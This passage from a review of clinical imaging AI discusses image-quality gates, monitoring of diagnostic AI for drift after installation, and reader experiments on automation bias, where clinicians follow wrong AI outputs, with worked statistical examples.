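The usual appearance-based score is PI-QUAL, now in its second version. Dias, Barentsz and colleagues (2026), in *Prostate MRI quality improvement*, explain that it combines technical requirements with how clearly the scan shows normal anatomy. A score of 3 is optimal, 2 is acceptable and 1 is inadequate. After a score of 1, the radiologist should not assign the usual cancer suspicion score and should generally advise a repeat scan. Exceptions arise when a large tumour is visible despite the poor scan, or when a repeat may not help, as with a man who has two metal hips. In his case, the report should state the cause of the poor quality and what the team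 did to reduce it.

Dias and colleagues want technologists to check the images and repeat poor ones before the patient leaves. Many faults can be fixed. For example, gas in the rectum distorts some of the images, but staff can remove it with a catheter or ask the patient to empty his bowel. In a US quality programme, the share of good examinations rose from 67% to 87% after sites changed their protocols, patient preparation and training. An appearance-based score helps with this work because it shows staff which part of the scan to fix.

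It is less useful for deciding when an AI can safely analyse a scan. Dias and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that researchers had not sufficiently studied how image quality affects diagnostic AI. That August, AuntMinnie's *AI framework could improve MRI quality control in prostate cancer* reported a study of this effect by Coelho and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center. The team trained a network on clear examples of low-quality and high-quality images to produce a continuous quality score. They then scored 568 other examinations and measured how well an AI and radiologists had detected significant cancer at different quality thresholds.

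As the threshold rose, the AI's AUC increased from 0.92 to 0.99 and the radiologists' accuracy from 77% to 85%. A hospital could use such results to choose a threshold that gives the performance it needs. With an appearance-based score, it has to assume that images that look acceptable are good enough for the AI. Sarah Verboom's mammography test gave reason to doubt this, because both AI systems lost accuracy on images that radiologists accepted.

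A higher threshold only removes scans from the accuracy calculation. It changes no readings, because radiologists had already read the scans in routine care, yet AuntMinnie describes the framework as improving their accuracy. Naik and colleagues similarly describe filtering images as improving a gene prediction model's accuracy from 33.8% to 68.9% in their abstract, but those figures are the model's accuracy on images the gate rejected and on images it passed, respectively. In both studies, patients benefit only if rejecting an image leads to a better one or to another test.

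The prostate study also came from one hospital and scored only T2-weighted images, the MRI type that shows the gland's anatomy. Diffusion images, which are also essential for finding prostate cancer, can have different faults. A site that wanted to use this method would need to test it with its own AI and count missed cancers and false alarms separately. Overall accuracy alone could be misleading, as in the Danish study, where it was higher on the bad images.

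### Who fails the gate

Image failures are more common in some patients than in others. Six of the studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed report problems with cataracts or other clouding in the eye, and two report problems with small pupils. In one US clinic, the AI failed to grade 6% of images from patients under 70 and 15% of images from those over 70. The risk of eye disease also rises with age.

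In the Mexico City study, 9.2% of patients had no image good enough for the AI to check for retinal disease. The residents diagnosed cataract in 25.6% of this group, compared with 9.2% of all patients. Another 15.4% of the group had bleeding inside the eye or a detached retina, which can need urgent treatment. These were patients at an eye hospital, so the percentages would probably be lower in a general practice. But a failed image can be a sign of disease, and a clinic that discharged these patients without examining them would miss such conditions.

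RetinIA is designed to use this. For example, it warns of possible clouding in the eye if a patient is at least 60, reports blurred vision and has no image of sufficient quality. Camacho-García-Formentí and colleagues compared its warnings with the residents' cataract diagnoses. The software flagged 14 of the 40 patients with a cataract diagnosis, so its warnings can prompt an examination but can't replace one. It also flagged 35 patients without a cataract diagnosis, some of whom may have had a different kind of clouding.

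Among people with inherited retinal disease, images from the youngest patients fail quality checks most often. Naik and colleagues ran their gate on 136,631 images, and it passed 39.0% of those from patients up to 15 years old and about 80% of those from patients over 50. Pass rates also differed by gene, at 93.1% for images from patients with *PRPH2* variants but only 27.1% for those from patients with *RDH12* variants, which cause disease early in life. Some of these eyes are hard to photograph, but the disease can also destroy the features that the gate checks for. Two of the eight good test images that the gate wrongly rejected came from patients with *RDH12* disease.

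The gate also passed a smaller share of images from Asian patients (67.7%) than from White patients (80.2%). The comparison does not separate ethnicity from age or gene, so we can't tell from it why the rates differ. A clinic should record failures by patient group and have a person check a sample of rejected images. If the rejected images are good, the gate needs correcting. Otherwise, those patients may need more time, eye drops or another kind of examination.

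### A quality check during brain surgery

Similar problems occur with tissue images. *Performance of intraoperative artificial intelligence-assisted label-free stimulated Raman histology* (Fürtjes, Al Shughri and colleagues, 2026) covers patients in Cologne and Freiburg who had surgery or a biopsy for a suspected recurrent brain tumour between July 2021 and March 2025. Stimulated Raman histology uses lasers to image fresh tissue in about three minutes, without freezing or staining it. An AI called GliomaReveal then estimates whether the tissue contains tumour, in time for the surgeon to act on the result. Several of the researchers work for GliomaReveal's maker, Invenio Imaging.

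Two neuropathologists judged 120 of 382 images (31.4%) inadequate for diagnosis, but 110 of those 120 passed the product's quality gate. The gate divides an image into small patches and requires at least 39 good ones. It sets no limit on the number of bad patches, so a large image can pass even if much of it is unreadable.

The researchers then simulated a gate based on the share of bad patches, with a cut-off of 21.6%:

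| | Inadequate images (120) | Adequate images (262) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 84 | 61 |
| Passed | 36 | 201 |

The new gate would have stopped far more bad images than the old one, but 15% of the images it passed would still have been inadequate. It would also have rejected almost a quarter of the good ones. These figures are probably optimistic, because the team chose and tested the cut-off on the same images. The cut-off also gives both errors equal weight. A stricter gate may be worth the delay if the surgeon can easily provide another sample, but if the tissue comes from a needle biopsy deep in the brain, a needless rejection could mean another pass of the needle.

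GliomaReveal had an AUC of 0.975 on the 262 adequate images. The researchers excluded the inadequate images because the neuropathologists could not establish a correct answer for them. In the operating theatre, the existing gate would have let the AI give a result on 110 of these excluded images, and the surgeon would not have known that its accuracy on them had not been measured.

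## Studies of monitoring after installation

A quality gate examines one image at a time, so it can miss a slight change that affects every image. A site has to compare groups of cases over time to find drift, a change in an AI's performance after installation. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), a simulation of a monitoring service for radiology AI, reports that sites often rely on informal user feedback, incident reports and audits of past cases, which can miss problems or find them late.

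### Four things a site can watch

| Signal | What it can detect | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming images | A new scanner, acquisition protocol or mix of patients | Days to months, depending on volume | Whether the AI has become less accurate |
| AI scores | Changes that affect the AI's output | Days to months, depending on volume | Errors that cancel out, and the cause of a change |
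| Agreement with the clinician's report | AI results that the clinician contradicts | Usually weeks, once enough reports are signed | Errors that the AI and the clinician share |
| Confirmed patient outcomes | Missed disease and false alarms | Days to years | Disease in people who have no further tests |

These signals can conflict. Suppose a site has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a disease. Before a scanner update, the AI flags 45 patients with the disease and 95 without it. After the update, it flags 35 with the disease and 105 without it.

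A test on the incoming images might detect the update but couldn't show whether the update did harm. The AI's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 70%, but it still flags 14% of patients, so a chart of its positive results would show no change. If radiologists read the images correctly without seeing the AI's results, agreement between the AI and their reports would fall only from 90% to 88%. A site would notice the problem more easily if it separately calculated agreement for patients whose reports mention the disease, which would fall by 20 percentage points.

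Confirmed outcomes would reveal the ten additional missed patients, but often too late to prevent more misses. A breast screening service the size of Aberdeen's would need more than a year to collect enough confirmed cancers. Outcome records are also incomplete because people with a positive result usually have more tests than people with a negative one, so a missed cancer may not be recorded until it causes symptoms or appears at the next screening.

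### Experiments on changing images

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested three ways to detect drift without knowing the correct diagnoses. They used 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020, from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, and a research model that recognises 14 findings. One method reduced each image to 512 numbers, another used the model's 14 outputs, and the third combined the two. Each method measured the difference between an earlier and a later batch of images. The researchers then shuffled images between the batches to see how often chance alone produced a difference that large.

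The arrival of COVID-19 was a real change to detect. A pattern of lung damage that had been uncommon before March 2020 became frequent, and fewer patients came to hospital with other illnesses. The combined method detected the start and end of the first wave late, partly because it compared 500 images from each of two periods of at least 30 days, so new images had to accumulate before they could affect the result.

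The model's average AUC hardly changed during the wave. But COVID-19 was not one of its 14 findings, so the steady AUC shows only that the model still ranked images well for those findings. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have known that its patients had a disease the model had no label for.

Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially, using batches of 4,000 images. The combined method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected increases in inpatients or people over 65 only when they reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. A site that relied on this method might be slow to notice a change among its older patients, even though they made up 62% of the patients in this study.

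Detection also depended on batch size. With 4,000 images, the method detected a 40% increase in men, but with 500 it detected none of the increases tested. The hospitals' usable X-rays averaged about 130 a day, so collecting 4,000 would take them a month, and a small hospital would need much longer.

These experiments provide less evidence about acquisition shift, because the researchers kept only images from the ten most-used machines and did not test the arrival of a new one. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise, brightness and rotation, and ran two public models on them. Using only 200 original and 200 altered images each time, a test on the models' internal features flagged 97% of the changes, while a test on their outputs flagged 52%.

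Badea and colleagues altered every image in a batch, whereas Kore and colleagues added more ordinary images of one group of patients, which is probably why the first study needed fewer images to detect a change. A site can therefore expect to detect a scanner update that affects every image much sooner than a gradual change in its patients.

Badea and colleagues showed that a detected change doesn't necessarily matter. The last layer of each model calculates its outputs as z = Wh + b, where h is the list of internal features and W and b are fixed numbers. If the features change by δ and Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so the outputs stay the same. When the researchers made six changes of this kind, the feature test raised an alarm for all six and the output test for none, and the models' errors did not meaningfully change.

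The results do not support monitoring outputs alone. Shifts in the average output probability best predicted increases in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, but a feature test best predicted losses in AUC. Both models had performed poorly on the unaltered X-rays, below the researchers' own minimum AUC of 0.75, so the results are better evidence about monitoring methods than about any clinical product.

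Image changes sometimes coincide with lower accuracy. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023) describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. When the researchers switched to images from a different equipment manufacturer, age group or hospital department, a drift test on the model's output probabilities detected the change and the AUC fell. The test was most sensitive to the change of manufacturer.

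Accuracy can also fall while the images stay the same. If a new guideline changed which lung nodules need follow-up, an AI using the old rule would begin to give wrong answers. Monitoring its images and scores would not reveal the problem, because neither would change, but disagreement with radiologists who followed the new guideline could.

### Turning a signal into an alarm

A site has to decide how large a change should trigger an investigation. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) describes statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that sets limits for normal variation and treats a value outside them as a warning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024) tested the method in a simulation of 100 images a day for 60 days. It could distinguish children's chest X-rays from adults' and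 one public collection from another. These differences are much larger than those caused by a change of reconstruction kernel, so the result doesn't show that the method would detect such a change.

Frequent tests also produce false alarms. A site that tested its images every week and investigated every p-value below 0.05 would have two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing, so a site that used their method routinely would need a stricter limit or a second test before acting.

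Pooling data from several machines gives larger batches but can hide a problem on one of them. An average across Aberdeen's five machines, for example, would have blurred the staggered jumps in recall. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for each hospital, with a combined view across all of them. The researchers tested this design in a simulation with real breast images. Each monitor has fewer cases than a pooled one would, so it needs longer to detect a small change.

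### How the Assess-AI registry works

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, a US registry that measures agreement between AI results and radiologists' reports. According to the ACR's *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (2024), a hospital sends the AI result, the final report and technical data from the image header. The AI record includes the product's name, its software version and the date it analysed the scan. The header data include the scanner's manufacturer and the number of CT detectors.

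Software on the hospital's system replaces patient, examination and physician identifiers with codes before sending the data, and removes identifying details from the report. Only the hospital can match the codes to its patients, so it can investigate individual cases later.

The registry then has to turn each report into a label. In an example from the American College of Radiology's (ACR) *Assess-AI FAQs*, a large language model labels the radiologist's report "positive" or "negative" for bleeding in the brain, and the registry compares this label with the AI result. The ACR calls the label "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it, and acknowledges that language models can invent findings or be overconfident. A yes-or-no label also fits poorly when a radiologist writes that a small bleed is possible and recommends another scan.

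The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes monthly dashboards that compare a facility's agreement rate with the national rate for the same product and use. The chart shows a 95% confidence interval for the national rate, but a small facility could easily fall outside it by chance. If the national rate were 95% from 100,000 examinations, its interval would extend about 0.1 percentage points either side, based on sampling error alone, compared with about 3 points for a facility with 200 examinations. The facility should calculate its own interval before concluding that its AI performs worse than elsewhere.

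The registry could also miss early changes in the AI's scores. The specification's examples record results such as "present", "right" and "large". A site that sends only categories like these would not see scores moving towards the operating threshold until they crossed it.

When disagreements increase, staff can look for a pattern by scanner or software version and then open the individual cases. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes an app that displays the images, report and AI result together inside the hospital. The paper's example of a scanner upgrade followed by a fall in agreement is hypothetical, not a case that the registry detected. Two of its three authors work for the ACR.

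By June 2026, 26 healthcare systems with 171 facilities had enrolled in the registry, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*. The American College of Radiology (2026) lists 12 supported uses, including detecting brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and collapsed lungs. Neither its announcement nor the article by Coombs and colleagues gives a national agreement rate or the number of faults the registry has found. They explain how the registry could catch a faulty product but give no evidence that it has caught one sooner than a hospital would have on its own.

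### When the report is not an independent check

A radiologist who sees an AI's result before writing a report may repeat the AI's mistakes. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026) compared an AI's results on 650 consecutive chest CT scans with reports by 18 radiologists who had full access to those results. If the AI and the radiologist both missed a nodule, the miss would count as agreement.

In the invented example, the AI missed 5 of the 50 diseased patients before the scanner update and 15 after it. Suppose radiologists who see no flag overlook 40% of the patients whom the AI misses, but correctly judge everyone else. The results would be:

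| | True sensitivity | Sensitivity calculated from reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 48 (94%) |
| After the update | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 44 (80%) |

The reports would still show a fall in the AI's performance, but they would make the AI look better than it is both before and after the fall, and make the fall look smaller. If radiologists accepted every AI answer, agreement would be 100% however poor the AI was. High agreement can therefore mean that the AI is accurate or that radiologists have stopped checking it.

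Expert review of disagreements between an AI and a radiologist can identify many errors, but not the ones that both made. The US health system Northwell compared radiologists' findings with those of an AI for blood clots in the lungs for about 17 months, ending in February 2023. As AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reported in 2024, experts then judged which was right when the two disagreed.

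Those shared errors are hard to find by random sampling. In the invented example after the update, the AI and the radiologists agree that 851 patients are healthy, but 6 of these patients have the disease. A random check of 100 of the 851 would miss all 6 about half the time. A site could first check patients who are more likely to have been misdiagnosed, such as those who later returned with symptoms, but the error rate in that group wouldn't represent the rate among all patients.

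*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* describes a more independent check of a brain-bleed detector at a UK teleradiology company. Thirty radiologists took part, and none reviewed their own earlier reports. They looked at the original scan before seeing the report and the AI's image. This order would fully protect their judgement only if they also recorded a decision before opening the report or the AI's image.

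The readers in Aberdeen's GEMINI study did not see the AI's output, so their decisions were independent of it. A service can easily hide the output while it tests a product without using the results in care. This is harder afterwards, because hiding the output from the radiologist also removes any benefit it provides. One solution is to have radiologists read a random share of cases without AI.

When a product reports autonomously, there is no radiologist's report to compare with its output, so even that flawed check is lost. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal. Without such a sample, the service would depend heavily on incident reports, which staff seldom file for medical devices.

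*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) uses a group of other AI models to assess how far to trust a brain-bleed detector's result on each scan. The method doesn't need a confirmed diagnosis or access to the detector's internal workings. But models trained on similar images may fail on the same patients, so they can agree on a wrong result, just as an AI and a radiologist can.

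Even an independent audit can mislead if its sample no longer resembles the patients. Kore and colleagues illustrate this with a change in the share of men and women, and a change in the mix of scanners can have the same effect. Suppose 8% of an AI's alerts are wrong on an old scanner and 20% on a new one. Each month, a site checks 90 alerts from the old scanner and 10 from the new one and finds that about 9% are wrong. If the new scanner later produces 90% of the alerts, the true error rate rises to about 19%, but the audit result will stay at about 9% until the site changes its sample.

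### What sites changed after testing and monitoring

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a recalibration at two screening services. The researchers set the first thresholds from past scans. After about two weeks of new screening they found the AI's recall rate too high, and adjusted the thresholds using the new data:

| | AI recall before | AI recall after | First human reader before | First human reader after |
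|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 6.7% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 10.0% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

At the first service, the human readers' recall rate rose in the second period while the AI's fell sharply, so the new threshold probably caused the AI's decline. At the second service, both rates fell, and a difference in the women screened may explain part of the decline. The rates also varied substantially from week to week, which makes a small drift hard to detect.

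The AI's AUC was 0.98 on both the past scans and the new ones, despite the data shift the study reports. Here too, the AI's ranking of scans stayed accurate but a threshold needed adjustment. Two weeks is much shorter than Aberdeen's wait for confirmed cancers, but recall rates don't show how many cancers a higher threshold misses. A service that resets a threshold this way still has to check it against confirmed cancers later and be prepared to change it again.

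Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic has released 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019 and recently increased its monitoring of them. They note that few published reports describe such monitoring in practice. A hospital planning its own programme therefore has little evidence about how often to expect a serious fault.

AuntMinnieEurope's *The five-year experiment* (2026) describes an imaging service that first runs each tool in shadow mode (its results are not used in care), then tries it at one site before a wider rollout. The service removes tools that perform worse over time or provide too little value, which makes withdrawal a routine decision rather than an admission of failure. Other hospitals would learn more if services that withdrew a product also published its name and version, the fault, and the number of patients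 affected.

### Phantom scans and patient data

Repeated phantom scans can fill some of the gaps in patient monitoring because they produce results before the AI analyses another patient. Staff can also check whether the AI receives the right series by sending the phantom images through the normal router.

Because results can vary at the same dose, as they did in Berlin, a site needs several scans before the update to learn how much results normally vary, and several afterwards for comparison. A phantom with many lesions of different sizes gives a better warning than one with a few obvious lesions that the AI always finds.

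Phantom tests can't detect a change in the patients, or show that radiologists have begun to accept wrong results. A new reconstruction method may also affect images of a phantom differently from images of human tissue. A site has good reason to pause the AI and investigate if phantom results worsen, but even if they stay the same, it still needs to watch the first weeks of patient results.

A site can test a change to the AI software by running the old and new versions on the same stored patient images. This keeps the scanner and patients constant, and the images include real disease. The test would not detect a scanner change, because the stored images come from before it. If a site updates the scanner and the AI software at the same time, it is hard to tell which one caused a problem.

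ECRI (2026), a US non-profit that evaluates medical devices, announced in December that it would analyse 12 months of data from AI devices in US hospitals and run its own laboratory tests on selected devices, under a contract from the FDA. If it publishes both kinds of result for the same product version, hospitals could see whether faults found in the laboratory predict faults when the device is used on patients.

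## Experiments on wrong AI outputs and on interface design

Reader experiments can measure how often radiologists make a mistake by following the AI, because the researchers know the correct answers and often choose which AI outputs will be wrong. A hospital can't measure this by comparing AI results with radiologists' reports. Some experiments also vary how the screen presents the output, to test whether a different design helps readers notice errors.

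### How often readers accept wrong outputs

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

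| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Weighted for 28 correct and 12 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A reader who accepted every AI suggestion would have been right on 70% of the 40 mammograms. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than this by using their own judgement, and only by about one percentage point. When an AI is wrong 30% of the time, overriding it improves accuracy only if clinicians correct its wrong outputs at more than 2.3 times the rate at which they change correct ones to wrong ones. The ratio was 2.6 for the very experienced radiologists and 1.0 for the inexperienced ones.

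Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms without one. The drop combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. A wrong category also isn't always a missed cancer, since categories 1 and 2, for example, both send the woman back to routine screening.

A later experiment, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, did include unaided readings. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), ten readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial product that marks suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 normal cases with false marks, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

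Both changes mean that readers recalled fewer women in the second round, so a general shift towards fewer recalls could explain part of the fall in sensitivity. The eye-tracking data offer some support for automation bias. With the AI, readers fixed their gaze on images of the missed cancers less often (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47) and for slightly less time. These differences are small compared with the drop in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

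False AI marks misled readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a false aneurysm. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

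However, experience doesn't always protect readers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older mammography study by Povyakalo and colleagues. Computer-aided detection raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from normal tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. A department that gave AI only to its best readers would not necessarily be safer.

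### A pathology experiment with natural errors

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI's own errors instead of planted ones. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate shown. The images came from three public collections, but the researchers had trained the AI on only one of them. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, which the researchers attribute to differences between the collections. The experts therefore faced errors much like those that acquisition shift can cause.

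An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one method of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted readings (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell. In 29 others, the AI helped an expert correct a wrong estimate.

The 7% is a share of all readings, including those in which the AI was right, so the share for the AI's wrong outputs alone must be higher. But an expert who first says 23% might say 27% two weeks later even without AI. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the switches in both directions may be ordinary inconsistency.

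Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the AI pulled the experts' numbers, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. They modelled each final estimate as

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × expert's first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate.

The two weights are nearly equal. An expert who first says 20% and then sees an AI estimate of 40% would end up near 30%. That crosses the 25% line, although the expert has moved only about halfway to the AI's estimate. An override log that recorded only whether the expert accepted the AI's number would count this as a correction.

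Overall, the AI still reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful switches in each condition, but the experts' final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident during the AI-assisted round relied on it more, so a pathologist's confidence in an AI-assisted answer is a poor sign that the answer is independent.

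### Experiments that find too little trust in AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026; first version 2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. When they showed professional radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's clinical background did. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same underweighting, or "automation neglect", in a separate experiment.

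In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the public data from the radiologist experiment, which cover 227 radiologists and 324 patients. The radiologists gave a probability for each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a rib fracture, and Martin compared their answers with the average opinion of five experts. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, a gain of about one correct answer in every 190.

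Differences in study design explain much of the contrast with Dratsch and colleagues. Dratsch's team deliberately made 12 AI suggestions wrong, after a run of correct ones, and examined how readers responded in those cases. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much weight radiologists gave to AI probabilities across all cases, whether the AI was right or wrong. In such an average, the cases where AI corrects a reader's answer can offset those where it makes the answer worse.

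A radiologist can also trust an AI too little and too much in the same decision. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same image. Suppose a radiologist thinks a faint shadow has an even chance of being pneumonia. If the AI's output were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by 4, from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. A radiologist who gives the AI half that weight multiplies the odds by only 2 (the square root of 4), for a probability of 67%. But if the AI's output is based only on the same shadow, it adds nothing and the probability should stay at 50%, so 67% is too high even though the radiologist gave the AI less weight than independent evidence would deserve.

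Telling radiologists to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would therefore correct one error and worsen the other. They need to know when the AI's output adds information they don't already have.

### Reading the image before seeing the AI

A department can limit the AI's influence by having clinicians read the image before they see its output. In Aberdeen's GEMINI study, neither of the two readers saw Mia's output, so when Mia failed to flag a cancer, this could not make them search less carefully.

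It is less clear what happens when the same person reads first and then sees the output. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had clinicians review a patient's history, test results and chest X-ray before seeing AI predictions, but asked for a diagnosis only after the predictions appeared. Wrong predictions still lowered the accuracy of the clinicians' treatment decisions from 62% to 50%, so looking first without committing to an answer is weak protection.

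A stricter design makes the clinician record a judgement before seeing the output. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, came close to testing this with 12 UK radiographers whose job includes writing diagnostic reports. In 2022, each looked at 18 X-ray examinations of the hand, arm or shoulder, then at a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then at the AI's classification of normal or abnormal. The AI was a research network built for the study. When asked about each kind of feedback, the radiographers said it would change their minds in only 0.7% of responses.

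A firm first judgement may protect clinicians from wrong advice, but it may also make them ignore correct advice. This study can't distinguish these effects, because no group saw the AI's output first and the researchers took the radiographers' own consensus as the correct answer. The radiographers were also experienced, and the AI's output may seldom have given them a reason to change their judgements.

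The radiologist experiment that Martin reanalysed could have provided a better test. Some participants saw the AI's prediction together with the image and others saw it afterwards, but the public data don't record who was in which group. In another part of the experiment, the AI appeared only at a second review of the same 50 cases, so any improvement there could come from the AI or from reviewing the cases again.

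Even if recording a clinician's judgement before showing the AI output doesn't improve accuracy, it lets a site count how often clinicians then switch from a right answer to a wrong one, or from wrong to right, as Rosbach and colleagues did. The extra step takes time, so a busy department could require it for only a random sample of cases.

### Boxes, similar cases and heatmaps

Many products show the clinician where they found something. The Radiological Society of North America describes an experiment on this choice in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). The 220 participants, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-ray cases with advice from a simulated AI. The advice came with either a box around the suspicious area or similar images from past cases. The participants' diagnostic accuracy was:

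| Explanation | AI advice correct | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the image | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar past cases | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong. At these rates, boxes would improve overall accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than three-quarters of the time. Participants also decided faster with boxes, whether or not the advice was correct.

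Accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was right than on the type of explanation. It was 69 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice when participants saw boxes, and 59 points lower when they saw similar cases. As in the 2023 mammography experiment, every case came with advice, so some participants might have misread the same X-rays without it.

A box around a finding helps a reader check an AI's answer only if the error is in the location. The commercial product in the Tianjin lung study found many solid nodules but mislabelled them as calcified. A correctly placed box around such a nodule would have made the wrong label look more convincing.

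Heatmaps can also look wrong when the AI's verdict is right. The UK radiographers disagreed with the heatmap on 45.8% of presentations of abnormal examinations, but agreed with the AI's verdict on 26 of 30 presentations. Their trust in the system was more closely linked to agreement with the heatmap than to agreement with the verdict. A poor heatmap could therefore lead clinicians to reject a correct verdict.

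Explanations may also lead people to trust wrong AI outputs. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) surveyed six radiology experts, who trusted a research model's wrong predictions more when it explained them with visual characteristics and example images. By contrast, in *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), Folke, Yang and colleagues found that medical experts who saw example-based explanations endorsed an AI's diagnoses of collapsed lung more often when the diagnoses were correct.

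Explanations can raise clinicians' trust in wrong AI outputs even if clinicians still endorse correct ones more often. A site comparing two explanation designs should therefore count overrides of wrong and correct outputs separately, instead of asking clinicians which design they trust more.

### Displayed confidence

In an RSNA press release, Dratsch suggests that an AI system could reduce automation bias by showing the probability of each output. The experiments so far give this idea little support. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the AI gave a score from 0 to 100 with every prediction, and its wrong predictions still did harm. Agarwal and colleagues also gave radiologists probabilities, and the radiologists did no better on average. But neither experiment compared the same output with and without a score, so neither isolates the effect of showing one.

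One example from the Nottingham experiment suggests that a low suspicion score can reassure readers. The AI put three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of 10%, 35% and 35%. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The same low scores on a cancer could have led readers to miss it.

Clinicians can also misread an AI's scores. Jabbour and colleagues rescaled their AI's scores so that 50 was the cut-off for a positive prediction. A score of 60 for pneumonia therefore did not mean a 60% chance of pneumonia, although a clinician in a hurry could easily read it that way. A site that displays scores should ask the vendor whether they are probabilities and check them against data from its own patients.

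Even a well-explained confidence score helps only if it falls when the AI is likely to be wrong, and under acquisition shift it may not. In Soliman's tests, simulating a different reconstruction kernel changed the measured size of lung nodules without lowering the detector's confidence. A radiologist relying on the displayed confidence would have had no warning, whereas a message that the AI had analysed the wrong series would have given a specific reason to check the measurements.

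### Warnings and training with known errors

General warnings appear to offer clinicians little protection against wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites evidence that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Labelling the source may not help either. Roy and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Gaube and colleagues attributed the same human-written advice to either an AI or a human expert. Inaccurate advice lowered clinicians' accuracy under both labels.

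A warning that an AI "can make mistakes" applies equally to every case, so it doesn't help the reader choose which outputs to check. More specific warnings might work better, such as a warning that the slices are too thick or that the product often mislabels nodules on this kernel. None of the experiments discussed here tested such warnings.

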